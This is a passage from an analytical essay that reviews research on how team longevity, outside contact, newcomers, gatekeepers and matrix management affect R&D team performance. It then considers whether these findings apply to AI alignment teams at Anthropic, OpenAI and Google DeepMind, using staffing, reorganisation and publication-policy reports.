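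### Weaker engineers or a slower technology

Long-stable teams may have had weaker engineers. The best engineers might leave after two or three years for better jobs, while the others stayed because no other employer wanted them. Group longevity would then rise as the quality of the team fell, and the people who left might take the team's best outside contacts with them. Old teams would have little outside contact and poor ratings, but the lack of contact would not have caused the poor ratings.

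The engineers' later careers are the best evidence against this. If the able people had already left, those who remained should have been promoted less often than engineers from teams of medium longevity, but the rates were about the same. Katz also found no significant differences in education or in the number of technical reports people wrote and professional journals they said they read. The journal result also counts slightly against the not-invented-here explanation, because people who think outsiders have nothing to teach them have little reason to keep reading journals.

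But the promotion rates come from few people. If the ten long-stable teams were of average size for this laboratory, they had about 57 members, and the 13% who became managers were only seven or eight engineers. The two-point gap between their promotion rate and that of engineers from medium-longevity teams has a margin of error of roughly ten points. Companies also tend to promote experienced people, and the long-stable teams probably had more of them, so similar promotion rates could mask a modest difference in ability, though I think a large one is unlikely.

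Members of older teams did not report slower technological change or more self-contained work than members of other teams, so Katz inferred that they needed outside contact just as much. Their reports also count against another possible explanation for the decline, that older teams worked on slow-moving technology, which would give engineers less to ask outsiders about and less chance to impress their managers.

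But these were the members' own judgements, and members of a team that has lost touch with its field will probably underestimate how fast the field is changing. The similar answers could mean that the older teams' technologies were changing faster than their members realised, or that the members were less cut off than they appear from their conversation logs.

### What measuring teams once cannot rule out

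Katz acknowledges in a footnote that he could not control for project phase, such as preliminary design, laboratory testing or transferring a product out of the laboratory. A chemist has good reasons to phone a university while designing a new fibre, but may have none while running the last tests on it. If teams in the later phases had usually been together longer, and managers found late-phase work less innovative, phase alone could produce much of the pattern.

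Most projects in this laboratory were probably long-running, so group longevity and project phase may well have advanced together. Phase would also explain why recent members of long-stable teams talked as little as the veterans did, since everyone on a team is in the same phase.

Poor performance could also reduce contact. A marketing manager who has had two disappointing fibres from a team may take the next request elsewhere. Katz accepts that causation probably runs in this direction too, but replies that other studies, which followed projects over time, found strong positive effects of communication on performance. Those studies are good evidence that contact helps in general, but we can't tell from them how much of the gap between these teams came from lost contact.

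The logs recorded whom engineers talked to and how often, but not who started each conversation, so they can't be used to distinguish a team that avoided other people from one that other people avoided. Katz and Allen also collected only one set of logs and one set of ratings, so they could not tell whether contact or performance fell first.

### The mediation test

Mediation means that one thing affects another through a third. The claim here is that longevity reduces communication, which lowers performance. If this fully explained the decline, an old team and a young team that talked equally to the right people should get the same performance rating on average.

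Katz tested this separately for research, development and technical service. He first predicted each team's rating from three kinds of communication: with teammates, with other divisions and with outside specialists. He then added group longevity and its square, so that predicted performance could rise and then fall, and checked whether the prediction improved. If communication already accounted for the effect of longevity, adding longevity should make little difference.

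His results are multiple correlations, which measure how closely the predictions match the actual ratings. Squaring them gives the share of variance that the predictions account for:

| Kind of work | Teams | Multiple correlation with communication only | After adding longevity | Gain in variance explained | Gain needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 12 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 5 points | 40 points |
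| Development | 21 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 12 points | 26 points |
| Technical service | 17 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 17 points | 36 points |

None of the gains is significant. Katz took this to suggest that longevity affects performance at least partly through communication. But the test had little power, as the last column, calculated from the sample sizes and his correlations, shows. When he fitted the same kind of curve to all fifty teams without controlling for communication, longevity accounted for only about 8% of the variance. An effect of that size would not have been significant in any of these three samples even if communication explained none of it, so Katz would probably have got non-significant results whether or not he was right.

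It would also be unfair to use the gains in development and technical service against him, even though they are larger than that original 8%. In samples this small, adding any two variables improves the fit by chance. Two columns of random numbers would add about 16 points on average in research, 9 in development and 13 in technical service, and the actual gains are not far from those. The results are compatible with communication explaining all of the decline or none of it.

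### Which contact seemed to matter

The partial correlations in Katz and Allen's April paper are more informative, because they give the link between longevity and ratings both before and after controlling for each kind of communication. They again cover only teams with a group longevity of at least 2.5 years:

| Communication controlled for | Development (12 teams) | Technical service (12 teams) |
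|---|---|---|
| None | −0.39 | −0.44 |
| With teammates | −0.46 | −0.20 |
| With other divisions | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| With outside specialists | −0.42 | −0.36 |

Controlling for talk with other divisions cuts the correlation between team tenure and performance by about half in development teams. Controlling for talk with teammates does the same in technical service teams. Controlling for talk with outside specialists changes the correlation little in either type of team.

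These teams did lose touch with academics and consultants, but that loss does not seem to account for their lower ratings. In technical service, communication within the team best accounts for the decline. This is a problem for the usual explanation of not-invented-here syndrome, in which a team that looks down on outsiders loses touch with them and its work suffers as a result.

Katz expected this for development teams, because a gatekeeper can bring in news from outside. His interpretation of the technical service results changed. In April, Katz and Allen counted outside contact as part of the explanation, because −0.36 was no longer significant. By December, Katz had concluded that outside contact did not explain the lower performance of either kind of team, and in his 1982 article he called talk within the team the most crucial for technical service. A change from −0.44 to −0.36 among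 twelve teams is too small to support either conclusion.

Outside contact may also have mattered more than these figures suggest. Engineers logged their conversations on only 15 days, and members of long-stable teams rarely talked to outside specialists. A typical long-stable team would have logged about three such conversations in total if the published rates are monthly, or about a dozen if they are weekly. With counts that low, luck strongly affects which teams seem well connected, and this tends to hide a real link between contact and performance.

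The result for development looks stronger, but it is also uncertain. Talk with other divisions had a correlation of −0.53 with longevity in these twelve teams. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that such talk accounts for about 0.18 of the 0.39, or nearly half. The margin of error on the 0.18 is about ±0.4, so talk with other divisions could account for all of the decline or none of it.

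Managers also gave teams credit for cooperating with other parts of the company, which could have produced part of this result by itself.

The evidence is thinnest for research teams, which matter most here because AI alignment work is closer to research than to development or technical service. Only six research teams had a group longevity of at least 2.5 years, too few for Katz and Allen to calculate partial correlations. Among those six, the correlation between longevity and ratings was −0.62, with a 95% interval from −0.95 to 0.39, so it doesn't establish that longer-lived research teams did worse. In the mediation test, which used all twelve research teams, talk with outside specialists was the only kind of communication that significantly helped to predict ratings. Katz thought the loss of such talk probably explained the decline in research. That is plausible, but it is mostly an extrapolation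 from earlier studies.

### Laboratories that had to move

Better evidence would come from cases where contact changed for reasons unrelated to the team's quality. The Jussieu campus in Paris comes close. After France banned asbestos from public buildings, a separate agency began clearing it from the campus in 1997, and laboratories often had to move at short notice with little say over where they went. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used these moves to study collaboration between pairs of laboratories. During the study period, 383 pairs came to share a building and 248 stopped sharing one.

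In any given year, only 0.4% of pairs of laboratories published a paper together. Moving into the same building made this 3.5 times more likely. Joint papers did not increase until at least two years after a move. They did not rise before it, as they might have if laboratories had arranged to move next to people they already planned to work with. The effect was clearest among pairs that had worked on different topics. Catalini's explanation is that these pairs had known little about each other's work, whereas laboratories in the same field could already meet at conferences.

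Catalini also cites a randomised experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who put scientists from one university in the same room for 90 minutes to share information. This raised the chance that two of them would apply for a grant together by 75%. The experiment shows that contact can cause people to work together, but not that losing contact makes their work worse.

When laboratories moved apart, Catalini found no clear change in how often they collaborated. He thinks scientists who already know each other can keep working together at a distance. Clancy, discussing the study in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, similarly argues that working near each other matters much less for keeping relationships than for forming them. The evidence that distance does little harm to existing relationships is weak because the estimates are imprecise. In one of Catalini's models, separation reduced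 joint papers by an estimated 36%, with a 95% interval from a 66% fall to an 18% rise. As with Katz's mediation test, the non-significant result does not rule out an effect.

Separation did seem to change the work. After laboratories moved apart, they gradually cited less of the same literature. Pairs that still published together also produced fewer papers in the most-cited quarter for their field. An industrial team that stopped meeting outsiders might likewise keep its existing partners for years while its work drifted away from theirs. This drift would not have appeared in Katz and Allen's logs, because the team would still be talking to those partners.

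The Jussieu laboratories also became slightly more inward-looking during the moves. The share of their co-authors based abroad fell by about two percentage points, as did the share of their campus co-authors from other laboratories. Yet they published more papers than laboratories that hadn't moved or had moved back, and their papers received more citations in total. Catalini warns that the moves changed many things at once, so these results don't show that turning inward was good for the laboratories. But they are weak evidence against the idea that less outside collaboration soon leads to worse work.

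None of this tests what happens to long-stable teams. Catalini did not measure how long the members of each laboratory had worked together, and a university laboratory usually gains and loses students every year. Joint papers are also a much narrower kind of contact than the conversations Katz and Allen counted, since an engineer can get a useful warning from manufacturing in a five-minute phone call that never leads to a paper.

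### When a leading scientist dies

A team's contact with outsiders also depends on whether outsiders want to approach the team. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied how the presence of a dominant scientist affects who works on a subject. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still doing research, and 3,076 small subfields in which they had recently been active. They compared these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists had not died.

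After a scientist died, papers in the subfield by former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Former co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the rise made up for the drop. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent research, and many did not cite the dead scientist.

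Papers by non-collaborators were also unusually influential. The number that ranked in the top 1% for citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. This is strong evidence that outsiders can bring valuable ideas to a subject, and that an established group can go without those ideas for years while its field appears to thrive.

Few of the dead scientists had been able to keep rivals out directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on panels reviewing grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. The increase was larger after the deaths of the most accomplished scientists, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Outsiders also seemed less likely to enter subfields whose researchers mostly wrote papers with one another, but that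 difference was not statistically significant.

Something similar could happen to a long-stable industrial team. If everyone in the company thinks of urethane as belonging to one group, a chemist elsewhere with a good idea about urethane may never mention it. The group would then hear less from outsiders even if its members were modest, curious and open to outside ideas. In Katz's account the members themselves withdraw, so a manager who relied on it would work on their attitudes. That would not help much if the contact was lost because outsiders kept their ideas to themselves.

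However, Azoulay and colleagues studied subfields, not teams, and a death that helps a subfield can hurt a team. The new ideas came from people who had never worked with the dead scientist. The former co-authors published less in the subfield, much as inventors produced fewer patents after losing a co-inventor. If a company had several groups working on urethane and one lost its dominant scientist, the company might benefit because the other groups could feel freer to try something new. A company with only one such group would have nobody else to take up the subject.

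## Do new members or gatekeepers restore a long-stable team?

The obvious remedy for a team that has closed itself off because its members have worked together too long is to change some of them. In April 1980, Katz and Allen thought the fibre laboratory's teams already showed that this would work. By December, Katz had withdrawn the result they relied on, though he still recommended the remedy.

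### The result that Katz withdrew

Katz and Allen expected teams with regular, gradual turnover to get the best ratings. They had only a snapshot of each team, so they could not see who had come and gone. Instead they measured the standard deviation of members' time on the team, which is zero if everyone arrived together and larger if the team has taken on one person a year.

They smoothed the ratings and found a peak at a spread of about three years, both across all fifty teams and among the older ones. They inferred that occasional new arrivals keep a team alert, while constant change harms it.

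The point about constant change doesn't follow from the data. A team that replaced everyone every few months would have almost no spread in tenure, because all its members would be fairly new. The teams with the widest spread must have had some very long-serving members.

Katz's closer analysis did not support the point about occasional arrivals. Spread and group longevity had a correlation of 0.51, so the curve for one could simply reflect the curve for the other. The correlation is partly arithmetical, because a team with low group longevity can't have a large spread. In a team of five with a group longevity of six months, the spread can be at most about a year, when one person has been there for two and a half years and the other four have just arrived. To have a spread of three years, the team would need a group longevity of at least about a year and a half. The teams at the peak could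 therefore include few, if any, of the new teams that managers rated poorly, whether or not turnover improved performance.

Katz then divided the spread of each team's tenures by its group longevity, which gives the coefficient of variation, and found no clear relation to performance, either overall or within the separate longevity bands. He also tested how lopsided or how peaked each team's tenures were, and found no clear relation there either.

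This means rotation was an untested proposal, not that it is useless. The same spread can come from steady recruitment or from a team of veterans that took on three people last month, and Katz couldn't tell these apart. His wording also became slightly more cautious. In April, new members "can prevent" a team from developing the syndrome, and in December they "should help prevent" it. In his 1982 article, Katz suggested rotation, among other measures, provided that teams don't press newcomers too hard to conform. He thought prevention would be easier than cure, and that a team already past five years might need to lose some of its veterans.

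His condition may be hard to meet. The few recent members of the fibre laboratory's long-stable teams communicated as little as the veterans, so they don't seem to have made those teams more open.

Mixed tenure may also bring benefits other than the ones Katz wanted. In *Demography and Design*, Ancona and Caldwell studied 409 people in 45 new product teams at five high-technology companies. Teams with more varied tenure worked together better, and so rated their own performance higher. More varied professional backgrounds went with more outside communication, which in turn went with higher innovation ratings from managers. If a team has lost touch with outsiders, it may therefore matter more that a recruit comes from another speciality than that she is new. They also found that diversity directly impeded performance, so a mixed team may have more ideas but more trouble carrying them out.

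### Experiments with newcomers

Unlike Katz, Choi and Thompson (2005) could decide who moved between groups. In *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, they had small groups work on two tasks that involved generating ideas. Between the tasks, they replaced one member in some groups and left the other groups unchanged. The groups with a newcomer then produced more ideas, and more kinds of ideas, than the unchanged groups. In a second experiment, the newcomer's arrival also made the remaining members more creative, so the gain didn't come only from the newcomer's own ideas.

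The experiment is evidence that a change of membership can cause a group to think more widely, and random assignment means the result can't be explained by livelier groups attracting more recruits. But the groups had only just met, so they had no products to defend or past decisions to justify to managers. Producing many ideas is also only a small part of an engineer's job, and the experiment doesn't show whether new members would help a fibre team choose better solvents.

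A newcomer who brings a better method still has to persuade the group to use it. Kane, Argote and Levine (2005), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Groups via Personnel Rotation*, studied small groups that folded paper boats on a production line. They moved one member of each group to another group, where the newcomer's folding method was either better or worse than the group's own. They led some pairs of groups to see themselves as parts of one larger group, and others to see themselves as separate.

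Groups tended to adopt a newcomer's better method if they shared an identity with the newcomer, and seldom did otherwise. This fits the engineers' account of not-invented-here syndrome well, but it is a problem for rotation, because the more a long-stable team looks down on everyone else, the more it needs a newcomer and the less likely it is to listen to one. A manager might do better to choose someone from a group the team already respects, although that person may think much as the team does.

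*Minority Influence in Work Teams* (Choi and Levine, 2004) bears on Katz's idea that teams become committed to past decisions. In the experiment, a newcomer suggested a change of strategy to teams that had either chosen their current strategy or been assigned it, and had either succeeded or failed with it. Teams were more open to the suggestion if they had been assigned the strategy, and if it had failed. A long-stable R&D team has usually chosen its own approach, and its manager may not notice that its performance has become mediocre. It would therefore not be very open to a newcomer's suggestions until something visibly goes wrong.

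### Changing membership in German sales groups

In *The preventative benefit of group diversification on group performance decline*, Li, Shemla and Wegge used personnel records to follow 279 sales groups, with 3,277 people in all, at a large German financial consulting company from 2004 to 2008. In 2005, changes to German pension and tax law forced the company to withdraw one of its most successful products, so every group had to find other ways to sell.

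The groups sold insurance and other financial products in one region, rather than doing research, and had nine or ten members on average. Most deals belonged to a single consultant, though colleagues gave one another advice and met every Monday. Li and colleagues measured performance as members' commissions relative to the company's average in the previous year. This measure fell from 1.15 in 2004 to 0.67 in 2008.

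The researchers fitted one line to each group's performance over the five years and another to the spread of its members' tenure. Performance fell more slowly in groups whose tenure spread grew faster, but this result was only marginal in the main model (p = 0.07). In a second model the result was clearer, and the benefit was smaller in groups that grew. Adding people had no benefit by itself in the main model.

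The benefit was also small. The average group's spread increased by 0.92 years between 2004 and 2008. With the main model's coefficient of 0.03, this increase would have saved about 0.03 points of performance by 2008, while the average group lost 0.48. Li and colleagues say that the average increase in spread prevented a decline of 8.26%, but they calculated this by multiplying 27.54% by 0.03, which is 0.83%.

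The study also found that groups whose average tenure rose faster declined less, which is evidence against rotation because replacing a veteran with a recruit lowers the average. Experienced salespeople probably had more clients and more products they could sell, an advantage that may matter less in R&D. Still, a manager guided by this study would want a wide range of tenures and a high average, whereas Katz wanted to keep the average down.

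The researchers even say that the best way to limit a decline is for shorter-tenured members to leave. That advice doesn't fit their own argument very well, because a group that loses its newest members usually then has a narrower spread of tenures.

The study also measured years with the company, not years in the group. A consultant who moved to the Munich office last week after ten years in Hamburg would count as having ten years' tenure. A group's spread of tenure could also grow without anyone joining, if people of average tenure left. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether newcomers themselves help, and no direct evidence about teams whose members have spent more than five years together.

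### When turnover helps in March's simulation

The organisational theorist James March built a simple model that separates the benefits of recruits from their costs. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), he imagined a world of features, each either +1 or −1. His main simulations used 30 features and an organisation of 50 people. For each feature, a person believes the value is +1, believes it is −1, or has no opinion. The organisation has a "code", its official set of beliefs, which starts out neutral on every feature.

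Each round of the simulation then goes as follows:

1. **People learn from the organisation.** Wherever a person's belief differs from the code's, the person adopts the code's belief with a fixed probability. If the code has no opinion, the person's belief stays as it is.
2. **The organisation learns from people.** Only those whose beliefs are more accurate overall than the code can change it. On each feature, the code may move to the majority view within that better-informed group. The larger the majority against the code's belief, the more likely the change.
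3. **Some people leave.** In the version with turnover, each person has the same chance of leaving, and recruits with random beliefs take their places.

In the second step, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is how readily the code learns. The exponent k is the number of better-informed people who disagree with the code on that feature minus the number who agree. If p is 0.5 and k is 3, the probability is 87.5%.

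Without turnover, everyone eventually agrees with the organisation's code, including its mistakes. This is a simple version of Katz's worry that the members of a long-stable team grow alike. Once nobody's beliefs are more accurate than the code, learning stops. March found that organisations ended up knowing more when their members adopted the code slowly, because people kept unusual beliefs long enough for those beliefs to improve the code.

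Turnover did not help when people were slow to adopt the code, because the organisation already had enough variety and more turnover mostly replaced knowledgeable people with ignorant ones. When people adopted the code quickly, moderate turnover improved what the organisation knew, but too much made it worse. Turnover also became more valuable when the world kept changing. If everyone agrees that a feature is +1 and it then flips to −1, everyone is wrong about it, and only a newcomer is likely to hold the right belief.

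March's recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. They were useful because they knew different things, while much of what the veterans knew was already in the organizational code. A manager who judges a recruit only by whether she knows as much as the person who left could therefore overlook the different knowledge she brings.

A recruit has only a narrow opportunity to change anything, though. Suppose the code is right about 24 of the 30 features. A recruit with random beliefs will be right about ten on average, including two of the six that the code has wrong. At first she has no influence, because the code is more accurate than she is. To gain any, she must learn almost everything the code has right and stay right about something it has wrong. Most recruits will lose their correct beliefs about those six features while learning the rest. An organisation of 50 that replaces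 a tenth of its people every round gets five recruits each time, and one of them may manage it now and then. A project team that takes on one person a year might wait a long time for such a recruit.

The model also assumes that the organisation can recognise which people are better informed, and the paper-boat experiment suggests that a team with not-invented-here syndrome is bad at this. March left out the harm that breaking up a team can do. His simulation gives a good reason to think that some turnover can help a closed group in a changing field, but a manager can't use it to decide how many people to move.

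### How slowly rotation works

Even if newcomers do help, gentle rotation takes years to change a long-stable team's average. Imagine a team of eight people who have all been there for six years. The manager replaces one veteran now and another every year, always choosing from the original members while any remain. A bolder manager replaces two at a time, and after the original members have gone, carries on with the two longest-serving. Group longevity then changes as follows:

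| Years since the first change | One a year: just after the change | One a year: just before the next | Two a year: just after the change | Two a year: just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | 6.25 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 6.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
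| 7 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If an eight-person team replaces one member a year, its average tenure barely changes for four years. In the first year the members gain eight years of tenure between them, and the veteran who then leaves takes away only seven. The average stays below Katz and Allen's five-year threshold throughout the year only after the last original member has left, seven years after the first replacement.

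Replacing two people a year keeps the team below the line for good after one year. But three years after the first change, nobody from the original team is left, and the average is at the bottom of the range that managers in the fibre laboratory rated highly. If a manager instead replaced two people in each of the first two rounds and one a year after that, the average would then stay between about 3 and 4.75 years, and the last veteran would leave five years after the first change.

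Average tenure depends on who leaves as well as how many people leave. Managers may find it easier to move the newest person, who has fewer responsibilities and fewer friends on the team. If the eight-person team replaces its newest member every year, it has the same turnover as in the slow plan, but the other seven people stay. Its average tenure therefore rises from 5.25 to 6.1 years after the second change and to 7 after the third.

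Faster rotation also breaks up more working relationships. A team of eight has 28 pairs of colleagues. Replacing one person breaks up seven of them, and replacing two breaks up 13, nearly half. Given how much inventors lose when a close collaborator dies, a manager should expect these breaks to do some harm.

All this assumes that a team's performance depends on its average tenure. If one newcomer can stimulate everyone else, as in Choi and Thompson's experiment, a team might improve long before its group longevity falls. But if newcomers mostly adopt the habits of the people around them, it might not improve until veterans are a minority, which takes four years in the slow plan.

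### Gatekeepers

A team could also keep all its members and rely on one of them to bring in information from outside. Katz and Tushman (1979), in *External Communication and Project Performance*, tested whether such gatekeepers help, evidently using the same laboratory and conversation logs. They defined a gatekeeper as someone in the top fifth both for talk within the department and for talk with people outside the company. Twenty projects had a gatekeeper and 40 did not.

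Overall, the two groups of projects had similar ratings, 4.70 and 4.53. The kind of work made a large difference:

| Kind of work | Projects with a gatekeeper | Projects without one | Correlation between having a gatekeeper and rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 | 9 | −0.47 |
| Development | 8 | 15 | 0.51 |
| Technical service | 7 | 16 | No significant relation |

Katz and Tushman explain this by shared coding schemes. Development engineers need someone to translate what outsiders tell them, but researchers don't, and a go-between may only get in their way. Katz and Tushman write of researchers that "in a sense they must be their own gatekeepers".

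The result for development is fairly solid for a sample of this size. The result for research comes from only 14 projects and would not be significant at the 5% level on a two-sided test, but it fits another finding from the laboratory. *Communication Patterns, Project Performance and Task Characteristics* (Katz and Tushman, 1979) reports that research projects did better when their members shared contact with outside specialists more evenly, while technical service projects did better when a few people handled most of it.

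Katz and Tushman think gatekeepers pass on news and also teach their colleagues how to talk to outsiders and make sense of the answers. In development projects with a gatekeeper, the other members' outside contact had a correlation of 0.55 with the project's rating. In those without one, the correlation was −0.21, leaving out the supervisor. If gatekeepers do teach these skills, a team could keep some of the benefit after its gatekeeper left. Alternatively, teams without a gatekeeper may have sought outside contact mainly when they were in trouble, as Allen suspected of the teams he studied in 1966.

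Having the supervisor talk to more outsiders isn't enough. Most gatekeepers were also project supervisors, but among development and technical service projects whose supervisors were not gatekeepers, those whose supervisors had more outside contact tended to be rated lower. A gatekeeper must also be someone colleagues talk to a great deal, and a manager can't arrange that by sending the supervisor to conferences.

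None of the five long-stable development teams had a gatekeeper, which Katz and Allen mention as interesting. The lack of one could explain how those teams fell behind, but the pattern could also be chance. Only eight of the 23 development projects had a gatekeeper, so even if having one were unrelated to group longevity, five projects picked at random would all lack one about 9% of the time.

The definition also makes members of old teams less likely to count as gatekeepers. When teammates talk to each other less, each has less chance of reaching the top fifth for communication within the department. A member might know many people at universities but not count as a gatekeeper because her colleagues had stopped asking her anything. Katz recognized that he couldn't tell whether the five teams had nobody suited to the role or whether a suitable person could no longer perform it once the others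 had stopped talking.

He also didn't know what would happen if a manager assigned a gatekeeper to such a team. The team might revive, or its members might "collude to ignore" the gatekeeper. The comparison of teams with and without gatekeepers doesn't answer this, because those gatekeepers had emerged on their own in teams that listened to them. An assigned gatekeeper would have to get the team to listen, like any other newcomer with a better idea.

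A gatekeeper may also not restore the contact that a long-stable development team has lost. The lower ratings of such teams seemed to have more to do with losing touch with other divisions of the company. A gatekeeper, by Katz and Tushman's definition, is well connected inside the department and outside the company, but may have no contacts in manufacturing. Katz and Tushman found in the earlier of their two papers that development projects did better when contact with other divisions was spread widely among the members. So a development team would need many engineers who talk to manufacturing themselves, as well as one person who can explain outside technology to the rest.

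In that paper, the total amount of communication, inside or outside the company, was not associated with better ratings across all projects. Katz and Tushman therefore doubted that transfer programmes meant to increase communication everywhere would do much for performance. They thought it might be more useful to strengthen relationships with particular people and departments. For example, if a team has lost touch with one factory, it makes more sense to move an engineer from that factory onto the team than to swap members with whichever group has someone to spare.

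### Influence from outside the project

Katz and Allen also suggested that a matrix organisation might keep a team together without letting it become isolated. In a matrix, an engineer has two bosses. The project manager is responsible for finishing the product, while the functional manager heads a speciality, such as polymer chemistry, and is responsible for the quality of the technical work. Engineers on a long-stable project might stay in touch with their speciality through the functional manager and colleagues in that department. For example, a chemist who has worked on the same fibre for eight years would still have a boss who asks why she isn't using the newer solvent.

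Katz and Allen (1981), in *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, surveyed project teams at ten organisations, including government laboratories, non-profits and private companies. They analysed 104 teams in which at least a quarter of the members had two bosses who did not report to each other. Members said which boss had more influence over the details of their work, their pay and promotion, who joined the project, and the wider organisation. Higher managers rated each team's performance against what they expected of it.

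Teams did best when the project manager and the functional manager had about equal influence inside the project. Taking work, pay and staffing together, only about 36% of teams were balanced, and in 44% the functional manager had more influence. Project managers tended to control the details of the work, while functional managers controlled pay and promotion in almost 80% of teams.

Teams did best when the project manager had more influence in the wider organisation, and worst when the two bosses had equal influence there. Katz and Allen had expected balance to be best outside the project as well as inside it. Members also saw the more influential project managers as better at getting resources, settling conflicts with other groups and making useful contacts. A project manager's outside contacts and technical judgement may matter less than the ability to get decisions from senior management.

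Successful projects might also make their managers influential. To check, the researchers looked separately at project managers who had been on the project for less than two years and so had little time to earn a reputation from it. On the five-point scale, their teams averaged 3.56 when the project manager had more influence, 3.22 when the functional manager did, and 3.07 when the two had equal influence. This makes reverse causation less likely, though a company may give its most promising projects to managers who already have influence.

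These results support giving a technical specialist outside the project real influence over the team's work, but not control of it, because teams did worse when functional managers dominated their internal affairs. They also suggest that a manager trying to open up a long-stable team should make sure the project manager has enough standing to defend the team elsewhere in the company.

Katz and Allen did not separate the matrix teams by group longevity, so we can't tell from their results whether this would help a team past five years. Katz did separate his 71 teams that way, but all their members reported to a single project manager. Neither analysis covers the case he had asked about in 1980, an old team whose members also answer to a functional manager. The functional manager can also become attached to old decisions. Someone who has approved a team's choice of solvent every year for nine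 years has almost as much reason to defend it as the team does.

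## Do the mechanisms operate in closed AI alignment teams?

Katz and Allen's study and those that followed it did not measure group longevity, outside contact and performance in AI alignment teams, so applying their results to such teams is inference. Most public staffing figures cover whole companies rather than single teams.

### How long people stay

Anthropic is barely old enough to have a long-stable team. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. A team there can reach a group longevity of five years by December 2026 only if its members joined, on average, by December 2021.

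Few of Anthropic's staff go back nearly that far. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that the company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Even if all 940 had been there since the start of 2021 and everyone else had arrived on the first day of 2025, the average time at the company would be only about two and a half years. The real average must be lower, because most of the 940 were fairly new too. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, describes an earlier year in which Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770.

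Fast hiring keeps average tenure low even if hardly anyone leaves. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives the data firm Zeki's figures for growth in research and engineering staff since 2022. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at each company two years later. If a company grows at a steady annual rate g and people leave at a steady annual rate h, average tenure settles at 1/(g + h) years. For OpenAI, g is 0.68 and h is 0.20, which gives 1.1 years. If OpenAI hired only to replace people who left, the average would eventually rise to 1/h, or five years.

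| Company | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Still there after two years | Average tenure if both rates continued | Average tenure if growth stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 80% | 1.0 years | 9.0 years |
| OpenAI | 97% | 67% | 1.1 years | 5.0 years |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 78% | 2.8 years | 8.1 years |

The last two columns are rough estimates that assume veterans are as likely to leave as newcomers. DeepMind had been hiring for more than a decade before 2022, so it probably has more veterans than the formula implies. An alignment team can also be much older or younger than the company around it, since people change teams without changing employers.

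Even so, average tenure on most alignment teams at these companies is probably well under five years, so the original finding about long-stable teams barely applies to them yet. Tenure is low mainly because the companies keep hiring. If hiring slowed, a team that only replaced people who left could pass five years without anyone deciding that it should.

### Teams that managers moved or broke up

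Reorganisation also keeps teams from staying together for long. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, calls this the latest in a long line of safety exits and team disbandments. The *Financial Times* reported that in the same month OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

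Google planned to move a team of roughly 90 people working on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation in early September. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), some staff worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. The team is separate from DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which does most of DeepMind's technical work on existential risk.

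A reorganisation does not necessarily turn an established team into a new one. Eight people who have worked together for four years keep their habits and shared past decisions when they get a new name and a new vice-president. Splitting them up, however, loses whatever they had learned about working with one another. On the staffing evidence, Hackman's worry that managers break teams up before they settle fits these companies better than Katz's worry that teams stay together too long.

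### What staff may publish or discuss

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Nolan says the new process made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. Alignment research could fall into either category. For example, a paper showing that a safety method fails on Gemini would expose a weakness in a product. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

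Google's alignment team is only partly closed. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list many published papers, including a study with the UK government's AI Security Institute, and say the team has advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. But they say that most of the work on reducing severe risks from Google's models is unpublished. The team's recent experimental work on debate is also unpublished. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can work out which is right.

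The limits on conversation may matter more than the limits on papers. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also describes a letter in which the three said Mikita Balesni, another of them, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them with other companies. OpenAI disputed their account and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

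An outsider can't judge who was right without knowing exactly what the three shared, but the effect on their former colleagues could be much the same either way. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement about safety. If a researcher can't tell which conversations with outsiders are safe, the easiest course is to have fewer of them, including some that the policy allows.

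### Commitment to past decisions

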